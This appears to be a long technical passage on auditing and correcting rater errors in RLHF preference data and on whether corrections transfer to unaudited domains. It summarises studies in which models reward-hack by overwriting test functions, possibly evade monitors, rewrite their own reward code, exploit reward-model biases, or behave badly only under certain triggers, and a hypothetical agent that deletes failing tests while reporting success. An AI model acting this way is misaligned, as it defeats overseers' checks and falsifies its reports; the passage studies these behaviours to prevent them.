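| What auditors do with flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
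|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Reverse every label | 100,000 | 5,750 | 5.75% |
| Delete every pair | 91,250 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Recheck without mistakes | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Recheck with 10% mistakes | 100,000 | 1,875 | 1.9% |

Reversing every flagged label corrects 4,000 errors but creates 4,750, a net increase of 750. Reversal takes little work and keeps every pair, but it reduces errors only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. In this example, that would require the detector to flag fewer than 4.2 percent of the correct labels.

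Deletion can tolerate a much less accurate detector than correction can, because it lowers the error rate whenever the detector is more likely to flag a wrong label than a correct one. But it also removes 8.75 percent of the data, and these pairs are often the hardest cases, because detectors tend to flag pairs on which models disagree or in which a tempting answer lost. In the earlier odds calculation, deleting a pair with a systematic error achieves only half as much as correcting its label. After deletion, the model's behaviour on hard cases depends on how it generalises from easier ones, where the confident answer may usually have been the better one.

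Rechecking gives the best data if a better rater is available. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each pair would need about 730 hours to recheck 8,750 pairs. Even a reviewer who got one flagged pair in ten wrong would leave only about a third as many errors as reversing the labels would. If the budget covers only some of the pairs, the auditors can recheck those that matter most and delete the rest or give them less weight.

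Giving a pair less weight is a compromise between keeping and deleting it. Let $c$ be the probability that a label is correct. Training can count both possible labels, one with weight $c$ and the other with weight $1-c$. When the two answers have equal scores, the net push towards the recorded label, compared with a fully trusted label, is

$$\text{effective weight} = 2c - 1$$

A label that is certain to be correct gets a weight of 1, and one that is as likely to be wrong as right gets 0, which is the same as deleting it. If a label is less than 50 percent likely to be correct, its weight is negative and training pushes towards the opposite label. Here 54 percent of the flagged labels are correct, so their weight is only about 0.09 and weighting does little better than deletion. It would help more if the detector could give each pair its own reliable probability.

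#### Different topics need different treatment

One rule may not suit a whole dataset. In an earlier example, raters chose the wrong answer on 700 of 1,000 pairs about drug interactions. If the detector works as well on these pairs as elsewhere, it flags 560 wrong labels and only 15 correct ones. Reversing the flagged labels then leaves 155 wrong out of 1,000, while deleting them leaves 140 wrong out of 425, about a third. Reversal is clearly better on this topic, although with the same detector it made the dataset as a whole worse.

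The detector may work much worse on drug interactions, though. Suppose it was trained on similar ratings and learned the same misconception, so that it flags 10 percent of the wrong labels and 60 percent of the correct ones. Deleting the flagged pairs would leave 630 wrong labels and 120 correct ones, and the error rate on the topic would rise from 70 to 84 percent. Auditors should therefore have an expert check a random sample of flagged pairs in each topic before applying any automatic rule there. (The source-aware cleaning rule described earlier also varies its treatment, by kind of data and level of agreement.)

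#### What a 26 percent disagreement rate measures

A disagreement between a model and the raters is easy to mistake for a rater error. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) reported 26 percent "alignment resistance" in HH-RLHF. In the results, this is the share of all 160,800 pairs on which a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF still gave a higher score to the answer the rater had rejected. The abstract, however, connects the figure to parts of the dataset where an AI labeller disagreed with human preferences.

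The figure therefore measures how often one reward model failed to reproduce its training labels. An earlier version, which hadn't trained on HH-RLHF, disagreed with the raters on 43 percent of the pairs. After training on the dataset, the later version agreed with the raters more often overall, but 8 percent of the pairs changed from agreement to disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreements presumably occurred because the model is fairly small.

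Rater errors probably explain some of the others. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each answer was helpful and harmless. Its preferences matched the raters' on 86 percent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with the raters, and on 34 percent of those where neither did. But GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the two answers in 73 percent of the dataset, so these rates must cover only the pairs on which it had a preference. The researchers' own reading also suggested that the answers in many pairs were nearly indistinguishable.

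Reversing every label the reward model disagrees with would be a mistake. When Min and colleagues had people recheck 100 random HH-RLHF pairs, the reviewers judged 13 labels wrong. The reward model disagrees with 26 labels in every 100, so even if those included all 13 wrong ones, reversing them would also change 13 labels that were correct or tied.

### Imperfect detectors in reinforcement learning

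During reinforcement learning, a detector checks answers from the current policy, so any cheat the detector misses can become more common. In 2025, researchers built a benchmark to compare ways of preventing this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems. The function `run_tests()` checked each solution, but the model could replace the real tests by writing its own version of the function. Without protection, the model discovered this loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps. The resulting models cheated on about 79 percent of the evaluation problems.

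The researchers used several monitors to flag cheating. They then either excluded flagged answers from the training update, which they called screening, or subtracted a penalty from the reward. Screening resembles deleting a pair, and a penalty resembles reversing the pair's label.

With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed near zero under penalties. It reached 0.9 percent under screening, because screening kept answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the tests, and this behavior spread during training. With either method, the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, a result the researchers couldn't fully explain.

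The imperfect monitors gave less tidy results:

- A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, although it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the cheats. Its penalties still gave some protection, but two of three runs with screening learned to cheat. Both methods noticeably reduced coding performance.
- A probe, which looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, was about 80 percent accurate. Penalties based on it prevented cheating in all three runs, while one of three screening runs failed.
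- The researchers also made a monitor that was 90 percent accurate by adding random mistakes to the perfect one. With penalties, one of its three runs learned to cheat.

A monitor's overall accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would prevent cheating. The researchers think the probe may have detected early signs of cheating, but they didn't establish this. Coding performance was better with more accurate monitors, though, because fewer honest answers lost their reward.

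The failure of the 90 percent monitor comes down to simple arithmetic. A program that passed its tests earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. A flagged cheat lost 3 points. If the monitor caught 90 percent of cheats, the average reward for cheating was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but incorrect program earned 0.5, so training still favoured cheating over honest failure. With a penalty of 4 points, the average reward for cheating would fall to −0.1. The break-even penalty is the reward for a successful cheat divided by the share of cheats caught, or 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3 points. A larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

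Screening also failed because a few cheating answers that the monitor missed could dominate an update. This could happen when an inaccurate monitor removed more than half of the answers, which left few in each update, most of them with low rewards.

Penalties can help in reinforcement learning even though reversal made the labels worse in the earlier example. In a fixed dataset, a false alarm and a missed error each leave one wrong label. In reinforcement learning, the policy repeats whatever earned a reward, so missing a cheat can do much more harm than wrongly penalising a legitimate program. If most flags were false alarms, however, penalties could still teach the policy to avoid good answers.

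This experiment tested one loophole in one small model, with three runs per setting. Overwriting a test function is much easier to define than misleading a patient about statins. In the runs that learned to cheat despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, the answers became much longer, and the judge was weakest on long answers. The researchers suspected that the model was learning to avoid detection, but they had too few runs to be sure.

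### Modelling how raters err

Auditors can also leave the labels unchanged and change the formula that turns them into scores. This keeps the hard cases in the data and avoids a yes-or-no decision about each label. But the results depend on whether the assumed pattern of errors is right.

#### Raters who reverse their answers

One method gives each rater a probability $q$ of reporting the preference that the underlying scores imply. If $\sigma$ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then

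$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = q\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-q)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), the earlier method Crowd-BT uses this formula and can identify and correct for malicious raters who systematically reverse their answers. A related model multiplies the score gap by a trust value for each rater. The model uses a rater's labels as given if this value is positive, ignores them if it is zero, and reverses them if it is negative.

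In the statin example, 70 of 100 lay raters preferred the wrong answer, A. If the developer assumes that $q$ is 0.9, A's estimated lead rises from 0.85 to 1.10 points, because the formula treats some of the votes for B as noise. If the developer assumes that $q$ is 0.2, B leads by 1.61 points, and the two assumptions fit the votes equally well.

More votes won't show which raters are reliable, because replacing every $q$ with $1-q$ and reversing every score gap leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The developer must either use outside information, such as a few pairs with known answers, or assume that most raters are reliable. If three pharmacists rated the statin pair along with the lay raters, that assumption could lead the model to treat the pharmacists as unreliable.

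A single $q$ per rater is also too crude for someone who is right about colds but wrong about statins. The model would need a separate value for each rater on each topic, and estimating those values would take many more ratings.

#### Changing the assumed rationality

Another method changes how strongly the ratings depend on the difference in quality. It multiplies the score gap by a rationality parameter, here called $b$ because $\beta$ already stands for the drift penalty:

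$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(b(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that labels are random at $b = 0$ and approach perfect accuracy as $b$ grows. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each rating its own value of $b$. A language model reads the prompt, the answers and the annotation, and estimates the probability that a cognitive bias affected the choice. A high probability lowers $b$, so the rating counts for less. In one example, a doctor's response mentions only having seen asthma on the patient's chart, which suggests anchoring, or relying too heavily on one early piece of information.

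Lowering $b$ helps only if the developer lowers it for the biased votes alone. Suppose the developer knows that lay raters struggle with statins and sets $b$ to 0.5 for all 100 votes. The best-fitting lead for A then doubles from 0.85 to about 1.7 points, because in the formula less sensitive raters need a larger difference between the answers to produce the same 70–30 split. If the developer instead sets $b$ to 0.2 for the 70 votes for A and leaves it at 1 for the others, B leads by about 1.1 points.

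To make that distinction, the language model has to identify the votes for A as biased. If it reproduces the raters' misconception, it may discount the 30 correct votes instead. Since $b$ stays above zero, the method can reduce the weight of a wrong label but cannot count it as evidence for the other answer.

#### Accounting for what raters know

A rater may care about accuracy but be unable to judge it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how closely an annotator's ratings are expected to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual correctness than models produced by existing methods.

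Suppose, for example, that lay raters notice only a fifth of the factual differences between answers, and ordinary training gives accuracy a bonus of 0.3 points. Dividing 0.3 by 0.2 gives 1.5 points, an estimate of how much the raters would value accuracy if they noticed every difference. If they actually notice half, the correct figure is 0.6 points.

That error might be tolerable, but the adjustment can do harm when raters hold a false belief instead of just lacking knowledge. If they prefer the false answer and accuracy has a fitted value of −0.3, dividing by 0.2 turns it into −1.5. The developer would have to model the false belief.

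#### Accounting for what raters could see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), whose work Emmons described with his stories about cleaning the house, also analysed whether developers can correct for a rater's partial view. When a rater sees an observation $o$, the rater has some belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which sequence of events $s$ produced it. The rater then judges the observation by the average value of those events:

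$$G_{\text{seen}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here $G(s)$ is how much the rater would value the events if they were fully visible. Ordinary training treats $G_{\text{seen}}$ as if it were $G$. If developers know the raters' beliefs, they can sometimes infer the true values.

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass. It has either fixed the bug, which is worth $F$ points compared with honestly reporting failure, or deleted the failing test, which is worth $D$. After a short report, raters think there is a 90 percent chance that it fixed the bug. After a report that also lists the changed files, including the test file, they put the chance at 50 percent. If their ratings give the short report a score of 2.5 and the longer one 0.5, then

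$$0.9F + 0.1D = 2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5F + 0.5D = 0.5$$

The solution is $F = 3$ and $D = -2$. The raters liked both reports better than an honest failure, but their ratings imply that deleting a test is worse than failing honestly. The developer couldn't have worked this out from the short report alone, because many combinations of $F$ and $D$ would give a score of 2.5. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears in some cases and remains in others, even when the model of the raters' beliefs is correct.

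A mistake about those beliefs can reverse the conclusion. Suppose raters are 80 percent sure the bug is fixed after reading the longer report, because few of them notice the test file. They then give that report a score of 2 instead of 0.5. A developer who still assumes they are 50 percent sure would calculate that deleting a test is worth about 1.4 points more than honestly reporting failure, and would train the agent to delete tests.

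Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to reduce this dependence on an exact model. They propose "belief model covering", which roughly means using a model flexible enough to include the raters' real beliefs without having to match them exactly. They tentatively suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. Developers would still need evidence that those representations cover what raters believe.

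### Limiting what the reward can depend on

A developer who can't describe how raters err may still know which features an answer shouldn't gain points for. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model around this idea. They divided the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

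$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,g_i(x,y)$$

Here $g_i$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. Gaebler and colleagues kept 89 criteria, mostly ones on which the answers differed enough to be informative. They had three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) rank answers according to the constitution, so the training labels came from AI raters rather than people. They then fitted each model's starting weights to its own rankings.

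For sycophancy, the grader generates a new answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion and checks whether the judgment changes. This works like the counterfactual pairs described earlier and keeps deserved praise from counting as sycophancy. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the weight on it was still positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference as Gemma's, but nobody could have seen it in a list of weights.

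The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy and for "performative independence", moving away from the user's opinion for its own sake. Like Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction, this changes the reward and leaves the labels unchanged. For each penalty strength, the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt from a fixed set of answers and trained the model to imitate the selected answers.

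The researchers had each model rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. At the strongest penalties, it was smaller than in the other models tested, but it did not disappear. The researchers attribute part of the remaining difference to grading mistakes, since a sycophantic answer can avoid even a large penalty if the grader gives it a low sycophancy score.

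They also tried a version in which the rankings determined the size of each weight but not its sign, so desirable behaviour couldn't get a negative weight, nor undesirable behaviour a positive one. The results were similar. This constraint is useful because developers can apply it to every criterion before they know which errors the raters have made.

#### Biased labels with no matching criterion

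In another experiment, a model had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person with a typically female or male name. The researchers planted a gender bias by changing an increasing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical job. Policies trained with standard reward models became more likely to follow the stereotype, even when they recommended films, which the biased labels hadn't covered. Policies trained with the rubric changed little, with or without the constraint on the weights.

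The rubric could measure whether a person's gender affected a recommendation, but not which gender it favoured. The reward therefore could not learn the stereotype directly, although it could still learn it through other criteria that correlated with it. The comparison may make the rubric look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers also fitted its weights to unaltered rankings from the three other tasks, but retrained the standard reward models only on the job recommendations.

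Gaebler and colleagues ran each setting once. They chose answers from fixed sets, which optimises the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning would. A more strongly optimised policy might find answers that score well on the rubric for the wrong reasons, especially through behaviour that no criterion covers. The scores also depend on the grader's knowledge. Even if a developer gave confident wording no weight, the grader would have to know about simvastatin to mark "Yes, perfectly safe" as inaccurate.

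## Whether correction carries over to domains nobody audited

In the gender-bias experiment, ordinary reward models extended a planted stereotype from job recommendations to films, although nobody had mislabelled any films. Developers who correct ratings hope that accuracy will spread in the same way. They can't check every domain, so they might check medicine and rely on a model rewarded for accuracy there to become accurate about tax law too, where lay raters' labels were used unchecked. But the model might instead learn to be accurate about medicine and to please raters in other domains.

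### A policy that fits every label

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, with 2,000 in each of 50 domains, and raters made systematic errors on 5 percent of the pairs. Auditors check ten domains, or 20,000 pairs, and correct all 1,000 errors in them. The other 80,000 pairs keep their 5 percent error rate, so 4,000 errors remain.

| Policy | Corrected labels it matches | Uncorrected errors it matches |
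|---|---|---|
| Goodness-tracker | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 4,000 |
| Approval-predictor that ignores the audit | 0 of 1,000 | 4,000 of 4,000 |
| Conditional policy | 1,000 of 1,000 | 4,000 of 4,000 |

The conditional policy answers truthfully in the ten audited domains and predicts the raters' judgments in the other forty. It is the only one of the three that fits the whole dataset. At 4.25 bits per systematic error, the figure from the earlier odds calculation, the remaining errors favor it over the goodness-tracker by about 17,000 bits. It also has to encode which 10 of the 50 domains were audited, but that takes only about 33 bits. Even the approval-predictor that ignores the audit beats the goodness-tracker by about 12,700 bits, because the dataset still contains four uncorrected errors for every corrected one.

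Checking a random fifth of the pairs, instead of ten whole domains, would remove the boundary between audited and unaudited domains, but the problem would remain. In the earlier example, auditors checked a random 90 percent of pairs, and the pairs they missed gave the process explanation an advantage of only about 30 bits. With 20 percent coverage, the rater's error should survive in 80 percent of disagreement cases under that explanation, and its advantage grows to about 13,750 bits.

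A real network might instead learn a separate patch for each of the forty domains, like the patched network described earlier. It would differ from the conditional policy only in a domain missing from the training data, such as gardening. The conditional policy has to treat gardening questions either like medicine or like tax law, and the labels don't determine which.

### Leaving unaudited domains out of training

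Developers can remove the reward for pleasing raters in the forty unaudited domains by not training on those ratings.

| Treatment of the 80,000 unaudited pairs | Disagreement cases left | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 4,000 | None |
| Leave them out | None | 76,000 |
| Keep the answers but discard the labels | None | 76,000 |

If developers leave the pairs out, the goodness-tracker leads the plain approval-predictor by about 4,250 bits and ties with the conditional policy. The labels no longer favour the conditional policy over the goodness-tracker, so the model's response to a tax question depends on how it generalises from medicine and the other audited domains.

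A model can still learn something about a subject from answers whose labels have been discarded. In one experiment on ChatGPT's rating data, OpenAI researchers trained a model to predict the text of all the answers, good and bad, before training it on preferences. This step helped the model learn more from unreliable preference labels. Training on the answers also exposes the model to any mistakes they contain, which is a drawback for an audit.

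Developers may also not need to leave out every unaudited domain, since errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose all 4,000 remaining errors fall in ten of the forty unaudited domains, so that a fifth of the labels in each of the ten are wrong. Checking 60 random pairs in each of the forty domains, or 2,400 in total, would almost certainly find errors in all ten. The developers could then leave out the 20,000 pairs in those domains and keep the other 60,000.

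#### How many good labels a model needs

A capable model may not need the 76,000 correct labels given up. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between correct labels, which they priced at one dollar each, and unreliable ones, which they priced at ten cents. A very small model produced the unreliable labels for yes-or-no questions about texts and everyday situations. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on those labels and then on the correct ones.

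| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Adding cheap labels no longer helped once the budget covered about 4,000 correct ones. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a general-knowledge exam, training on 256 to 1,024 correct examples elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. Mallen and Belrose interpret this as training a model to report knowledge it already has, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it something new.

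An audit that produced 20,000 corrected pairs would supply far more than the number at which cheap labels stopped helping in these experiments. But every test question came from the same task as the training labels, and Mallen and Belrose leave transfer between domains to later work. Their results suggest that a developer can discard unaudited labels in a domain that also has plenty of audited ones, but they don't cover a domain such as tax law when all the audited labels are about medicine.

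### Two different generalisation problems

A developer who trains only on the audited domains relies on the model to generalise from easy cases to hard ones. The audited labels are few, but the auditors are nearly certain of each one, perhaps because several pharmacists checked it without time pressure. It is not yet known whether a model trained on these labels will also be accurate on questions too hard for any pharmacist.

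A developer who keeps the unaudited domains has to hope that the model can learn the truth even though some labels are wrong, more often on hard cases, and nobody knows which ones. Better checking would help with this, but it would do little for a developer whose labels are already correct and who needs to know what the model will infer from them.

Most evidence on these two problems comes from experiments in which researchers know all the correct answers and hide some of them from the model.

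#### Copying a weak supervisor

Unreliable labels are the main subject of the OpenAI research that Wentworth and Davis argued about, in which a large model (the student) learned from a small model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what it can do:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{small model}}$$

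If the small model gets 60 percent right, the student gets 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all of the small model's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. On ChatGPT preference data, the task closest to a rating audit, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question.

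They also tested how the pattern of errors affects the result, using science questions and simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. In one version, the labels came from a weaker classifier that used some of the same features as the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student was barely more accurate than those labels. In another, the researchers flipped labels at random until their accuracy matched that of the first set, and the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random noise to the weaker classifier's labels, the student recovered roughly that classifier's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the noise and presumably kept the systematic mistakes.

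In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the small model's verdict to every prompt and asked for the student's own. The student could match its training labels just by repeating the verdict, and the share of the gap it recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people, but nothing in particular would have taught it how a small language model makes mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors much more easily, so their main results may be too optimistic for human ratings.

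#### Trusting the student's own judgment

One of their remedies rewards the student for being confident, even when it disagrees with the label. During training, the target mixes the small model's label with the student's current prediction. For the largest students, that prediction eventually made up three quarters of the target. With the weakest labels and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. When the student could trivially copy the labels, however, the method recovered only about 5 percent.

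Stopping training early also helped. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than the labeller, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against long training on weak labels, arguing from theory that the strong model will overfit to them. Burns and colleagues could find the best stopping point only by checking the student against correct answers, which they call cheating because a developer in the situation they are modelling wouldn't have them. An audited sample could provide those answers, but only for the audited domains, and a stopping point chosen using audited medical data may be too late for unaudited tax law.

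#### From easy questions to hard ones

Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct labels for easy cases only. In chess, they trained on puzzles people find easy and tested on puzzles rated above 2000, which are hard for most players. Training improved average performance, often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in the training set. On the hardest puzzles, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

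Language tasks gave better results. The researchers had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and trained students on the easiest 30 or 50 percent, with correct labels. As the students got larger, their accuracy improved faster than it had with unreliable labels. This only weakly supports leaving unaudited domains out, because the results were preliminary and the difficulty rankings were noisy. GPT-4 tended to rank longer questions as harder, even when the extra text might have made them easier to answer.

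In these tests, the hard questions belonged to the same task as the easy ones, but moving from an audited domain to an unaudited one usually changes the subject as well.

### Reward models in unfamiliar domains

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to pick the better of two answers in one domain, then tested them on the same task in another. They did this for 69 changes of domain, mostly using LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023.

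The reward models often did well when only the subject changed. One trained on Python programming picked the better answer to questions about US history 84 percent of the time. A developer might conclude from this that checking code is enough to get good judgments about history.

The researchers then built tests that separated following instructions from the features that usually go with it. After training on ordinary questions and instructions, a reward model preferred blatantly disobedient answers if the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey. Reward models also preferred correct answers when the instruction explicitly asked for incorrect ones, and they favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions. In the training examples, good answers were always also the sort of text a helpful person might write online, so the models could learn to recognise either.

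Clymer and colleagues compared the trained reward models with an untrained rule that picked whichever answer was more probable as text according to LLaMA. Across the tests, the trained models chose the same answer as this rule 70 percent of the time and the correct answer only 66 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that training favours features that were common in the text LLaMA was originally trained on, but they found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, popular misconceptions about medicine or tax would be especially likely to remain after an audit of some other subject.

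For the 15 hardest changes of domain, the researchers compared seven training methods by how much each improved on the rule that needed no training. A method that did as well as training directly on the new domain would have scored 48 percent. The best method, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad ones, scored 12 percent and was near or below chance on six of the 15. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4 percent, even though it was the most accurate method when training and test questions came from the same domain (94 percent, against 86 for the method that transferred best). An auditor therefore can't choose a training method by its accuracy in the audited domains.

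Larger models did better when only the subject changed, but on average they did no better on the tests built to expose misleading features. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers tested only reward models, not policies trained against them.

#### When something else stands out more than truth

More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer methods avoid this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They pretended to have no reliable labels for a set of tasks, then tried to get true answers from Llama 3.1 models. Some methods used no labels. Another trained a probe on correct labels for a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the harder tasks.

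One task was to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. The researchers added a distracting feature to one solution at random, so the feature was unrelated to correctness. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution. In others, the solution had extra punctuation or an unusual tense. The methods did worse with these features present, and the drop was largest for the features that stood out most to the model.

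On political statements, the methods had to judge either whether a statement was true or which political side it favoured. Most identified the political side even when the task was to judge truth. Similarly, on online comments, the methods picked up toxicity at the expense of other qualities. Canavan and colleagues found no method that handled these problems reliably, and combining methods helped only partly.

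Trusting the student's own verdict could have the same weakness. If agreement with the user is more salient to a model than accuracy, rewarding the model's confidence could make it more sycophantic. The earlier success on language tasks may be partly due to datasets in which correctness was the most obvious feature. Canavan and colleagues make this criticism of the standard tests for the methods they studied, but they did not rerun the OpenAI experiments.

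### Clean behaviour that depends on the setting

These experiments measured whether accuracy transfers. A model that learns the conditional policy could also behave well wherever people test it but still behave badly in settings that resemble the uncorrected data.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced models of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. They started from an earlier finding that training a model on a narrow kind of harmful output, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Mixing in good examples seemed to prevent this.

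In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. The model then gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions and was as truthful as before on a general test. But it gave some harmful answers when questions unrelated to recipes mentioned fishing or the sea. The rate was 8.7 percent when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 percent when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

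The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either.

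This is a problem for the plan to clean only some domains. The models behaved well on the test questions in one setting and badly in another, though nobody had trained them to do this on those questions. They generalised the good examples to ordinary prompts and the bad examples to prompts with a fish or a code template in them. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong.

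The comparison with rating errors is loose, because a recipe for poisoned fish is much worse than an overconfident answer about statins, and the models learned by imitation instead of from ratings. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial. They also point out that diluting the bad data made the models behave badly less often, even when the triggers were present. On a few questions, though, harmful answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as that share grew. If something similar holds for ratings, a partial audit could make some behaviours worse even as it improves the average.

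#### Exploits that spread and corrections that spread less

In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), bad behaviour spread to cases that training hadn't rewarded. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave a model false beliefs about 52 biases of AI reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of these biases and held others back for testing. The model also exploited held-out biases.

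*Diff Mining* found traces of one of the held-out biases, that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. The paper compared the model's next-word predictions with those of the model it came from, and on Spanish text, words for colours stood out.

This is close to the missing experiment described earlier, in which researchers would reward one kind of rater error and look for another. It is good evidence that a model can learn the general aim of pleasing its grader, because chocolate in recipes and colours in Spanish are linked only by the grader supposedly liking both. But the model had been told about the held-out biases, so the experiment doesn't show that it could work them out for itself. It also doesn't test whether training a model to stop exploiting some biases makes it stop exploiting the rest.

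*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested whether correcting mild reward gaming also reduces a more serious form. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to game the reward, beginning with agreeing with a user's political views. In a small share of trials, the models then rewrote their own reward code, which they had never been trained to do. Retraining models not to game the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it. These models had already learned to game the reward before they were corrected, so an audit that corrected the ratings before training might do better.

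The most favourable result comes from Gaebler and colleagues, whose penalty for sycophancy also reduced it on topics they had left out of training. Their reward named the unwanted behaviour directly. Corrected labels only give examples, and a model could take a thousand corrected statin pairs as a lesson about sycophancy, about confident wording or about medicines. (As the experiment with 146 honest programs showed, correct answers can also teach something nobody intended.)

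### A test with withheld errors

Because the evidence is mixed, developers who plan to rely on transfer should measure it on their own model. They can correct some known classes of error, leave others uncorrected, and check whether the trained policy improves on the uncorrected classes.

Suppose auditors have reference judgments for six classes: confident mistakes about medicines, agreement with a user's false beliefs, padding, invented citations, false reports that software tests passed, and undeserved praise for poems. The developers would proceed as follows:

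1. Choose two classes to withhold, before anyone sees results.
2. Train one policy on the original ratings, one with the other four classes corrected, and one with all six corrected.
3. Give all three policies new questions from the withheld classes, and count how often each gives the bad answer that raters tend to prefer.
4. Repeat with different pairs of classes withheld, until each class has had its turn, and with several training runs for each choice.

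If $e$ is the share of bad answers on a withheld class, a measure like the one in the weak-to-strong research gives the amount of transfer:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{e_{\text{original}} - e_{\text{four corrected}}}{e_{\text{original}} - e_{\text{all corrected}}}$$

Suppose the policy trained on the original ratings praises bad poems 40 percent of the time, the one trained on ratings with four classes corrected does so 34 percent of the time, and the one trained on ratings with all six corrected does so 10 percent of the time. Transfer is then 6/30, or 20 percent. With 500 test poems per policy, the 6-point improvement has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true transfer could be anywhere from zero to about 40 percent. A useful test needs thousands of questions, or at least the same questions for every policy so the auditors can compare answers one by one.

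The developers also need to decide whether to keep the withheld pairs, with their errors, in the training data. Keeping them imitates a product that trains on unaudited domains. Removing them imitates a product that leaves those domains out, and the baseline policy should then train without them too. Running both versions would show whether dropping the unaudited domains is worth the loss of data. If transfer is near zero with the pairs kept but substantial with them removed, the remaining errors were overriding what the corrections taught.

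A conditional policy can look better than it is if all the test questions come from a tidy file written by experts, because the model may treat them like audited questions. Following Dubiński and colleagues, the developers should ask each question in at least two styles, one typical of the audited data and one typical of the unaudited data. They should also include good poems and users whose beliefs are correct, since a model that has become generally more critical would otherwise seem less sycophantic. They should keep the results for each class separate, because corrections about medicines might well transfer to food supplements and not to poetry, which an average would hide.

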